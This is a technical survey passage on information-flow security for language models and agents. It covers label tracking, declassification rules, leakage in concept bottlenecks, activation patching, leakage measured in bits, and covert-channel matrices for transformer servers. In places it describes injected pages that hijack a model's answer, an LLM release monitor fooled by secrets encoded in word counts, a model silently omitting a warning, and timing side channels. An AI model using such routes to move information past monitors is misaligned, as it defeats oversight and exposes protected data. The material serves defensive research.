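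Štorek and colleagues proved the bound in Lean 4, but only for small changes around a given prompt. Xu and colleagues show that such a measure shrinks towards zero as a model becomes certain of its next token. They construct a case where the measured influence is below one millionth even though different text would flip the output. This is a serious weakness for yes-or-no decisions, which models often make with near certainty. Their tool Sightline uses attention instead and takes a single pass of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. In a test on an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attacker's call got past an integrity policy.

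Both methods examine a model's internals, though they can use a small open model in place of a closed one. Neither reruns the model without the inputs it has ruled out, so if they wrongly drop a label, the original answer is passed on with the restricted information still in it. In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the same mistake only makes the answer less accurate.

### Rules for releasing a secret

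Better labels don't help when the answer really does depend on the secret. The system then needs a rule for declassification. Suppose a company lets a model read a confidential takeover file. The file contains the company's highest bid, which is a whole number of millions from 1 to 1,024, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. They may question the model, but it may answer only yes or no. Sabelfeld and Sands's four dimensions each add a condition:

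- **What:** the policy releases only whether the board has approved a bid.
- **Who:** the owner of the file chooses the question.
- **Where:** one small program turns the model's output into yes or no, and nothing reaches outsiders by another route.
- **When:** the program answers only after the company has announced its interest.

Delimited release makes the first condition exact. The designer lists the expressions, called escape hatches, that the system may reveal. The system must pass the weakened two-run test for declassification with those expressions as the released facts.

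For the takeover file, the only escape hatch is the board's decision, so two files with the same decision must produce the same answer even if they contain different bids. The escape hatch must be chosen carefully. Sabelfeld and Sands consider a policy that releases a hash, or scrambled version, of a password. If no two passwords have the same hash, a program that prints the password itself also satisfies the definition, because two inputs with the same hash must have the same password.

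Robust declassification, which concerns who controls the release, requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learns no more than one who only watches. The takeover system fails this test if an attacker can make the model answer a different question by planting a page in the file. Costa and colleagues note that their rule on consequential actions, used without the check on recipients, gives a form of robust declassification. Confidential data may then leave, but only if the decision to release it was based on trusted data.

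*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives a formal treatment of where information may leave. One of its examples is a device that encrypts messages for a network. Messages arrive unencrypted on the Red side and leave on the Black side. The body of each message must pass through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network has to read it. Red may influence the bypass, and the bypass may influence Black, but Red must not influence Black directly. Denning's ordering can't express this because it is transitive and would also allow the direct flow.

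Rushby's definition, which builds on work by Haigh and Young, depends on the order of events. For any history of the system, deleting every Red action that no encryption or bypass action follows must not change the output Black sees. In the takeover system, the file corresponds to Red and the outsiders to Black, and the yes-or-no program is the only route between them. Rushby adds that specifying what the units on the route must do is a separate problem. A bypass that copied whole messages into their headers would still satisfy the definition.

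### Counting the bits

A sequence of n yes-or-no answers can take 2ⁿ forms, so it reveals at most n bits. This holds whatever the model has read and whatever an attacker makes it do. The bid has 1,024 possible values, or 2¹⁰, so identifying it takes 10 bits. If outsiders choose the questions, they can ask whether the bid is above 512, keep halving the remaining range, and learn the exact figure after ten answers. If they are limited to five answers, 32 possible bids remain.

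Restricting the kind of question outsiders can ask slows the leak. If they can only guess a figure and hear whether it is right, their first guess reveals about 0.011 bits on average, and they may need as many as 1,023 guesses to learn the figure. But Sabelfeld and Sands point out that a policy allowing equality tests against any value can, in principle, reveal the whole secret.

The count must cover everything the observer can distinguish. If the program sometimes returns an error, each reply has three possible forms, and five replies can separate 243 cases instead of 32. Measurable delays increase the number further. The limit must also apply to the file rather than to each user. Otherwise, two people with five answers each could pool them and work out the bid.

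Even a correct count of the bits released doesn't establish delimited release. The owner may ask whether the board has approved a bid, while the model answers yes whenever the bid is above 512. The outsider still receives only one bit, but it reveals something about the bid's size instead of the board's decision. An opaque model's output format can limit the amount of information released but can't determine which information that is. To control that, the owner would need evidence about how the model computes its answer, or an ordinary program that looks up the decision.

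Some systems use another model to approve releases. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model receives the protected records and a proposed output, and returns either SAFE or BLOCKED. The paper reports very low leakage and attributes it partly to this narrow task. But only the verdict is limited to one bit. If it is SAFE, the whole text is released, and a harmless-looking message could encode the bid in its number of words.

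*SafeFlow* (2026) is stricter, since a model's explanation can point to relevant evidence but can't authorise a release by itself. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise lets a classifier block a release or refer it for further review, but never approve it. Each approval in *Agent libOS* covers one release of an exact piece of content by a named actor to a named destination. According to its design documentation, this does not establish noninterference.

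### A release point inside the network

Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to build a similar release point into a network. The first part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, and the second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. In principle, this has the form of Rushby's policy, because information from the image may reach the prediction only through the concepts.

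The concepts are usually scores between 0 and 1, and the spare precision can carry other information. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 both mean that a bird probably has red wings, but the second part of the model can treat them differently. If it can distinguish 100 levels, one concept can carry up to 6.6 bits instead of the single bit needed to record whether the wings are red. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people in photographs as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". Its accuracy doesn't suffer, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem.

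Researchers had described this leakage by 2021, and later work tries to measure it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by comparing the predicted concept Ĉ with its true value C. A concept leaks if

**I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),**

where Y is the label the model has to predict and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In the basketball example, the score for "young" reveals more about whether the person is male than the person's actual youth does. Leakage between concepts means that one concept's score contains extra information about another.

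*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.052 for the standard model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. These three ranked in the same order on leakage between concepts. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The measure detects extra information in the concepts, so a model that bypasses them gets a nearly perfect score. Leakage estimates can also be unreliable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute it.

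One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the second part reads it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to restrict the information. If the network has no bypass, ten rounded scores carry at most ten bits, whatever the weights are. But the network can still output "young" for everyone on a particular team, so rounding, like the yes-or-no program, limits the amount of information without guaranteeing its meaning. Closing the bypasses can also substantially reduce accuracy, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

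A release point inside a transformer would have to block many more routes, since the residual stream carries information past every layer and attention connects the positions. The text a model writes between passes is a more natural release point, although hidden states can carry information around it. *Permit* (2026) instead adjusts a model's hidden states according to the user's permissions. On a medical test, models with an ordinary prompt leaked restricted information about 97% of the time. The best version of Permit reduced this to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. These rates apply only to the prompts tested, and other prompts might extract more.

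### What the model itself hides

Critics can object that label tracking doesn't show what happens inside the model. A model may hold a password in the residual stream at a full stop, or follow a hidden rule learned in training, and the labels would show neither. Defenders reply that the protection doesn't depend on the model. *APPA* (2026), another labelling system for agents, assumes that the model may request any tool call, and doesn't rely on the model working correctly to enforce the policy. If the model has read a password, everything it later produces carries the password's label, wherever the network stored the password.

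This is a good reply for information that arrives with a label, provided the software keeps the label for as long as the model keeps the information. In DeLise and Cromelin's experiment, the remaining cache entries still revealed a code after the code's own entries were gone. A tracker that dropped the label with those entries would have missed the flow.

The reply doesn't cover what the model learned in training. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and public, so confidential records in its training data have no label, and a backdoor in its weights counts as trusted. The reply also doesn't cover harm that the policy permits. Their main policies treat responses to the user as inconsequential and check only tool calls, so a model that deliberately left a warning out of a summary for its user would pass every check.

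## The view that dependence should be tested by intervention

Masks and labels describe the routes that information could take through a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know which routes a network actually uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

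The case for testing is that a trained network may use far fewer routes than its structure permits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a small language model completes one type of sentence. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate attention weights and add their results to the residual stream. They accounted for most of the model's performance on the task with 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position. Labels based on the network's structure would have marked everything after the first name in the sentence.

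### Comparing two runs

The most direct test applies the definition of noninterference. An analyst runs the model on a prompt, changes the token at one position, runs it again, and compares what the observer sees. A difference shows that the output depends on that position, but not how the information reached the output.

Activation patching looks for the route by copying a hidden state from one run into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) traces the method to work from 2020, and *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three passes:

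1. Run the model on the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its hidden states. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the third pass moves towards "Paris", the saved state holds information that can produce that answer in the new context. To measure the effect, let m be the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome":

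**recovery = (m(patched) − m(target)) / (m(source) − m(target))**

If m is −4 for the target, 4 for the source and 2 after patching, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that recovery can exceed 1 if a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the answer the other way. Researchers usually repeat the test at many layers and positions, which could include a full stop, a sink token or a step of written reasoning.

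Patching a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, tests one link at a time. It delivers the head's output from the other run only to a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final prediction, and keeps the change from passing through any other head on the way. The model then computes everything after the receiver as usual, and the analyst measures the change in the final score.

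A third method cuts attention between two positions. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They set the match scores between the final position and the subject's tokens to minus infinity, as a causal mask does, but only in a window of adjacent layers. Cutting this link in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's original answer by up to 60%. Cutting the link to the non-subject tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation ("is owned by") before it receives information about the subject.

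Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may already have crossed in earlier layers. It can also go through a third position. Russinovich's span veto blocks both routes because it applies at every layer and to every position outside the span. The results also may not carry over to other models. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs contributed most to gathering facts about the subject at its last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models.

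Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation. Suppose an analyst claims that an attention head passes on only whether a name is repeated. If that is right, replacing the head's output with its output from any other prompt that matches on this fact should leave performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that the explanation permits and measures how much of the model's performance remains. This resembles the test for declassification, in which two inputs that share the released fact must look the same to the observer.

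### Tracing a name through GPT-2

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely in a typical case, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

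For the comparison run, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, then used path patching to send each head's output from that run directly to the final prediction. Only a few heads had a large effect. Patching three of them, called "name movers", sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads give the right name's position 59% of their attention on average and copy the name to the output. Patching two others raised the logit difference, so those heads normally work against the right answer.

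Working backwards, Wang and colleagues found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John" and earlier heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. They tested the full circuit, which has 26 heads, by replacing the output of everything outside it with the average output over prompts with random names. The logit difference was still about 3.10, or 87% of the original.

If the circuit works by picking the name that is not repeated, mentioning Mary a second time should mislead the model. When Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference rose slightly.

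### What a result proves

One pair of runs with different outputs is enough to prove dependence if the secret caused the difference. Random sampling and hardware that rounds differently from run to run can also change an output, so the comparison has to rule out both.

Unchanged outputs support only a statistical claim. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs show no difference, an analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than one pair in a thousand would show one. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, and one exception is enough for a leak. The attention head that Xu and colleagues describe, which responds only to particular text, would pass most random tests.

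Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how misleading samples can be. They searched small image-recognition networks for circuits whose output stayed close to the whole network's on sampled images. They then checked whether the outputs stayed close under every small change to those images. Depending on the dataset, this held for only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits.

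Patching a hidden state gives weaker evidence of dependence than changing the input. Changing the input compares two runs that can both happen, whereas patching combines a state from one run with the rest of another, and perhaps no prompt would produce that combination. A changed output then shows that later layers can respond to the patched state, but they may never do so in ordinary use. An unchanged output doesn't rule out dependence, because another part of the network may have compensated for the patch. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends looking for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

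### Compensation

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues removed them all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had the largest direct effect on the answer. Someone who relied on this test alone would conclude that the original three heads hardly matter. Removing those three to keep a name secret would also have left almost all of the leak in place.

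*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) measures the compensation, or self-repair, with an approximate formula:

**change in logit difference ≈ −(head's direct effect) + self-repair**

If a head contributes 4 to the logit difference and removing it lowers the difference by only 3, self-repair is 1. For one of the name movers, self-repair increased with further training on the same task, so the results of an ablation (removal) test can become out of date after fine-tuning.

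Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of the components said to "repair" a network after damage were already active as counterweights, rather than switched on by the damage. If one neuron raises the answer by 4 and a second responds by lowering it by 1, deleting the first also removes the second's response. The total then falls by 3 rather than 4, even though no new component has switched on.

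To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how other components responded. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. If a component had switched on after damage, its response would have stayed flat and then jumped.

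This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is a standing balance, but it covers only one task and one answer position. In a further test of Wang and colleagues' circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found both a release of suppression and a growing backup response. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least part of it depends on indirect routes.

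One remedy is to vary the strength of an intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did, because deleting a component shows the effect at only one strength. Another is to remove components in groups. Wang and colleagues proposed that a complete circuit should keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. A search for subsets with large discrepancies found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something important.

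In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect of patching one component includes such interactions, so it also depends on the states of the other components. The interaction term grows with the distance between the original and patched states, and is negligible only where the model is almost linear between them. They also find that each obvious way to remove this term has its own flaws.

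### States the model never reaches

Setting a head's output to zero may produce a state that no prompt would produce. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages instead, but an average of real states may not occur in practice either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* showed that common interventions often push states outside their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a path that the model doesn't normally use.

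The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of a state. They often want to do this because a single neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, and a concept may correspond to a direction across many neurons. Patching that direction, or subspace, can produce a misleading result.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if a secret is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", but no later computation uses it. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The output therefore doesn't depend on the secret through this state. The source run has the state (1, 0) and the target run has (−1, 0). If an analyst patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers increase equally, the target state becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, and the analyst wrongly concludes that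 the model uses the secret. Copying the whole state would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this happens in language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They planted extra pathways that stayed silent on every test prompt. After each intervention, they switched these pathways off to check whether any success had depended on them. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

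Many researchers use distributed alignment search to find a direction to patch. The method trains the direction until patching it gives the expected answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes went through those pathways. They provided a shortcut that was easier to use than the model's own mechanism.

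Liu and Chen found that rejecting patched states far from normal ones is an unreliable remedy. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Successes through a planted pathway were often closer to normal states than genuine successes were. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags a state if it is more than two standard deviations from normal, and treats it as a problem if the patch also has at least a tenth of the full effect. Any patch that reverses the answer has an effect that large, so for these patches the rule depends on distance alone. The distance measure it uses scored between 0.28 and 0.82 across Liu and Chen's tests.

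Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the model while keeping each neuron after the patch within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of neurons was unusual. Projecting the later states onto nearby normal ones raised most of these lower scores to 0.73 to 0.85, but one stayed at chance.

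They also tried to prevent the problem by penalising directions that led to unusual states in later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of pronoun successes that used a planted pathway from nearly all to under 5%. But the penalty failed when they barred the search from the part of the state that held the genuine signal. At least 92% of the remaining successes still used a planted pathway.

Planted pathways show that the illusion is possible, but not that it is common. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and no whole-state patch did. But this test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range, so it could easily have missed similar cases that arise naturally. When the search in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B excluded the main signal, about 30% of the successes on "is"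 or "are" looked suspicious.

### Certifying a neighbourhood

Some researchers have begun to replace samples with proofs about every input in a small region. Hadad and colleagues join a network to a copy of its circuit, give both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount. This is close to self-composition. They used it to search for circuits that provably match the network throughout the region. These circuits were similar in size to those found by sampling, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models, and the computation needed for such proofs in the worst case grows very quickly.

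*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to attention in language models. It certifies three properties of an attention head under every small change to the vectors that encode a prompt: the same position keeps the highest attention weight, the weight on chosen tokens stays above a threshold, and the spread of attention stays within a range.

For the first property, they write a rival position's match score minus the leader's as a polynomial in variables that range from −1 to 1. If this difference is −3 + a − 0.5b + 0.25ab, it can't exceed −3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, so the rival's score always stays below the leader's. Using the same variables for queries and keys preserves the relationship between them, which simpler methods lose.

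One study compared the share of cases that could be certified with the share in which a search found no counterexample. The true share should lie between the two. The permitted changes were smaller for the larger models.

| Model and layer | Certified | No counterexample found | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
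| GPT-2 small, second layer | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The bounds are tight in the first layer of GPT-2 small and much looser in the second. The largest model Zhang and colleagues tested was GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. Beyond the first layer, the method also needs a limit on how far the network departs from a linear approximation. They estimate this limit from 30 sampled points and add a safety margin. They also prove a bound, but it is too loose to be useful, so the reported results rely on the estimate. A search found no wrong certificate in 450 checks, which is encouraging, but the results for deeper layers have not been proved.

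The method can refine findings from single prompts. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues could certify for all 60 prompts that the smallest changes tested would not move one head's highest attention weight to a different position, but they could certify this for the other head on only one prompt.

The main weakness for noninterference is that the region is too small. In BERT-tiny, the permitted changes were only 3% to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in the vocabulary, so the region around a prompt contains no other text, and no alternative secret to compare. Image networks have this problem to a lesser degree, because a slightly changed image is still a possible input.

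Zhang and colleagues also tried a much wider region spanning five paraphrases of a sentence. Certification rates for the highest attention weight then ranged from 0% to 57%, depending on the head and the sentence. A head can pass on a secret even when its attention weights are perfectly stable, because the weights determine only how much it reads from each position, and the values at those positions can still change.

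## The view that leakage should be measured

An intervention can prove that a network's output depends on a secret, but noninterference treats even the slightest dependence as a failure. Wurm expects trained networks to fail by margins too small to matter, and a password checker must violate noninterference to be useful. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, conclude that the real question is "not whether or not programs leak, but how much". Measuring leakage in bits distinguishes a network that reveals a thousandth of a bit from one that reveals the whole password.

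### Shannon leakage, min-entropy leakage and capacity

Let S be the secret and O what the observer sees. Shannon leakage is the average amount by which seeing O reduces the observer's uncertainty about S:

**Shannon leakage = H(S) − H(S | O)**

H(S) is the entropy of the secret, which is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value. H(S | O) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. Min-entropy leakage depends instead on V, the chance that an attacker names the secret correctly in a single try:

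**min-entropy leakage = log₂( V(S | O) / V(S) )**

One bit of min-entropy leakage therefore means that the attacker's chance has doubled.

Suppose a four-digit PIN is equally likely to be any of 10,000 values. An attacker enters one guess, and the machine answers yes or no.

- **Shannon leakage:** The entropy starts at log₂(10,000), or 13.29 bits. One time in 10,000 the answer is yes, and all 13.29 bits disappear. Otherwise 9,999 values remain, and the entropy falls by only 0.00014 bits. The average fall is about 0.0015 bits.
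- **Min-entropy leakage:** Without the machine's answer, one try at naming the PIN succeeds with probability 1/10,000. With it, the attacker either knows the PIN or can pick one of the 9,999 remaining values. The chance of success is now 1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × (1/9,999) = 2/10,000. It has doubled, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Channel capacity is the most a program could leak under any starting probabilities for the secret. For the PIN machine it is 1 bit, because an attacker who thought 1234 had a 50% chance of being right would learn a full bit by trying it. Heusser and Malacaria explain that the capacity of a deterministic program is the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce as the secret varies. Checking one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by Shannon's measure, but the capacity is still 1 bit.

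*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) relates the measures to different attacks. Shannon entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions an attacker with the best strategy needs to find the secret, while min-entropy applies to an attacker who gets one guess. According to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), Shannon's measure suits repeated use of a channel, but not an attacker who receives only one or a few outputs. Min-entropy leakage is therefore the better measure for a thief with one guess at a PIN at a cash machine, and Shannon leakage for how much data a hidden channel could carry in a month. Capacity is the safest choice when nobody knows what the attacker already believes.

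The choice of measure can change which of two programs appears to leak more. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, describes two programs that handle a random secret. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last 9 bits. If the secret is 64 bits long, program A leaks 8.2 bits by Shannon's measure and program B leaks 9, but by min-entropy program A leaks 61 bits and program B leaks 9. A language model that reveals a password in one conversation out of eight resembles program A, and an average such as Shannon's measure would understate the danger.

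Min-entropy leakage can mislead in the other direction, by overstating the risk. One guess at a random secret always leaks 1 bit, however long the secret is. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2011) calculates this for a two-bit password, where the attacker's chance rises from 1/4 to 1/2. For a 64-bit password it rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 2 in 2⁶⁴, which is harmless, so the attacker's final chance of success is worth reporting along with the leakage.

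Leakage also depends on the observer. In the earlier example, a secret lowers the probability of the most likely next word from 0.61 to 0.60. If the secret's two values are equally likely, the customer who sees the exact probabilities learns the whole bit. Someone who sees one randomly chosen word can guess the secret with a chance of 50.5% instead of 50%, a leakage of 0.014 bits. Someone who sees about 26,000 random words from the same prompt can guess correctly 95% of the time, which is nearly the whole bit.

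### Covert-channel analysis in certified systems

Before measuring leaks, an analyst has to find the channels. Lampson doubted that anyone could list them rigorously for a complex system. In 1983, Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, proposed a systematic search:

1. List every attribute of every shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and every operation that a program can request.
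2. Draw a matrix with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation. Write R where the operation reads the attribute and M where it modifies it.
3. Add indirect reads. If logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users, an operation that reads the list may also reveal something about the passwords. It gets an R in the password file's row. Repeat until there is nothing to add.
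4. Examine each attribute that one program can modify and another can read. For a storage channel, look for a way in which the sender could force a change, the receiver could detect it, and the two could coordinate. For a timing channel, both also need a clock, and the sender must be able to alter how long the receiver waits.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how US evaluators expected developers to use such methods. The developer labels each entry as a legal channel, a useless one, one whose sender and receiver are the same, or a potential covert channel. A potential channel counts as real only if somebody can find a scenario in which it works. This step matters because automatic flow analysis raises many false alarms. In the SCOMP system, it flagged 68 flows, of which 14 caused covert channels.

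Kemmerer claimed only that the matrix increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel. The matrix's quality depends on the description used to build it. Gligor compares a matrix drawn from the manuals of an operating system, Secure Xenix, with an automated analysis of the system's source code. The manuals omitted about half of the operations that affected one variable and a third of those that affected another.

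The analyst then estimates how fast each channel could carry data. Gligor's guide uses assumptions that favour the attacker: no noise, no other programs running, and no time lost on coordination. If N(t) is the number of different messages the sender could transmit in t seconds, the capacity is the value that log₂ N(t) / t approaches as t grows. In one Secure Xenix channel, the sender either fills a shared table of files or leaves a space in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. Its capacity was 47.6 bits per second. Another channel, which used directories, had a capacity of about half a bit per second.

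The US Defense Department's criteria for certifying secure computers, known as the Orange Book, suggested limits for these rates. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies channels above 100 bits per second as "high" bandwidth, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below 1 bit per second are listed as acceptable in most settings. The section also recommends that, where possible, the system be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds.

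Gligor acknowledges that these limits are weakly justified and gives two examples of why they should depend on the secret. Suppose a system stores 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second takes about 200 seconds to leak one image, so in an hour it leaks less than 0.2% of the collection. A 64-bit encryption key that stays valid for eight hours is much more vulnerable. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks it in under 11 minutes, and Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead.

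### A matrix for a transformer

The matrix below applies Kemmerer's method to a server that runs a transformer for several users at once. It is an original illustration, not a published analysis. The columns show who can write and read each attribute instead of listing every operation, to keep the matrix short. Expert capacity applies to models that route each token to a few of many experts. If an expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens can fill it and displace another user's.

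| Shared attribute | Who can write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at a token position | The token there and earlier tokens in the same request | That position and later ones in the request, and anyone with access to the internal vectors |
| KV cache | The request that first processed the text | Later positions in that request, and other requests if the server reuses the cache |
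| Quantisation scale, if the batch shares one | Any user in the batch who can produce an extreme value | Every user in the batch, through the rounding of their own numbers |
| Expert capacity, if the batch shares it | Any user whose tokens go to that expert | Users whose tokens the full expert turns away |
| Timing | Any user whose request occupies the hardware | Anyone who can time a response |

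The policy determines which entries matter. If the user wants a summary of a web page, later positions have to read the page's hidden states, but the same flow is a leak if the model should ignore the page. The shared quantisation scale and expert capacity have no legitimate use as routes between users. A designer could close both routes by giving each user a separate scale and expert capacity, though the system would run somewhat more slowly.

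Indirect reads connect the rows. Suppose Alice's request contains a secret. The secret changes the hidden states, which influence when the model ends its answer, and the length of the answer affects how long the hardware stays busy. If Bob's request has to wait for Alice's, Bob can indirectly read Alice's hidden states by timing his wait.

Kemmerer's method fits neural networks imperfectly. It assumes that only one process runs at a time, but a server computes a whole batch together. It also assumes a sender who cooperates with the receiver, and an ordinary network may have no such sender. For a worst case, an analyst can assume that the weights encode the secret as efficiently as possible. A matrix based on a general description of transformers would probably also omit the shared quantisation scale, which Küchler and colleagues found by checking actual model files. Gligor's comparison of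 manuals with source code shows the same weakness in relying on descriptions.

### What a token and a hidden state can hold

The matrix shows which routes exist but not how much information each can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 holds at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, which is enough for a four-digit PIN. A model that writes 50 tokens per second can therefore transmit up to 850 bits per second through ordinary text, well above the rate that the Orange Book classed as high.

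A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold at most 65,536 bits, almost 3,900 times as much as a token. This limit comes from the storage format and is not a measurement of how much information flows. Many of the possible bit patterns may never occur, and later layers may be unable to distinguish many of those that do.

The prompt often limits how much information the hidden state can hold more tightly than the state's size does. In a deterministic model with fixed weights, the tokens so far determine the hidden state, so the state can't have more possible values than there are possible texts of that length. This limit is about 1,700 bits after 100 tokens, and it stays below the limit set by the state's size until about 3,860 tokens.

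Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *KV-PRM* that a KV cache contains more information than text. They assume that a hidden vector of d numbers combines d independent meanings, each present, absent or reversed. Under this assumption, writing out the cache without loss would take on the order of d / log|V| tokens for each position, where |V| is the vocabulary size. With the figures above, that ratio is about 240. However, the ratio is another measure of capacity. In their training procedure, the model computes the cache from the text, so the cache can't contain any information about the answer's correctness that the text and the model together lack.

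Their experiments suggest that the cache has a different advantage, which is that earlier computation has already put the information into a form that is easier to use. Shannon's measure doesn't capture this. They trained one scorer to judge mathematical reasoning from the cache and another to judge it by rereading the text. The cache-based scorer matched and often beat the text-based one, with up to 5,000 times less computation.

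### Usable information and probes

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the distinction with encryption. An opponent's encrypted messages can have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, yet be useless to someone who can't decrypt them. The paper therefore measures information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. In the notation of *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the usable information that X provides about Y is

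**I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)**

Here V is a set of predictors, not the guessing chance used earlier. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves when it can read X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they achieve without it. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. With a restricted V, decrypting a message can increase its usable information, although processing can never increase its Shannon information.

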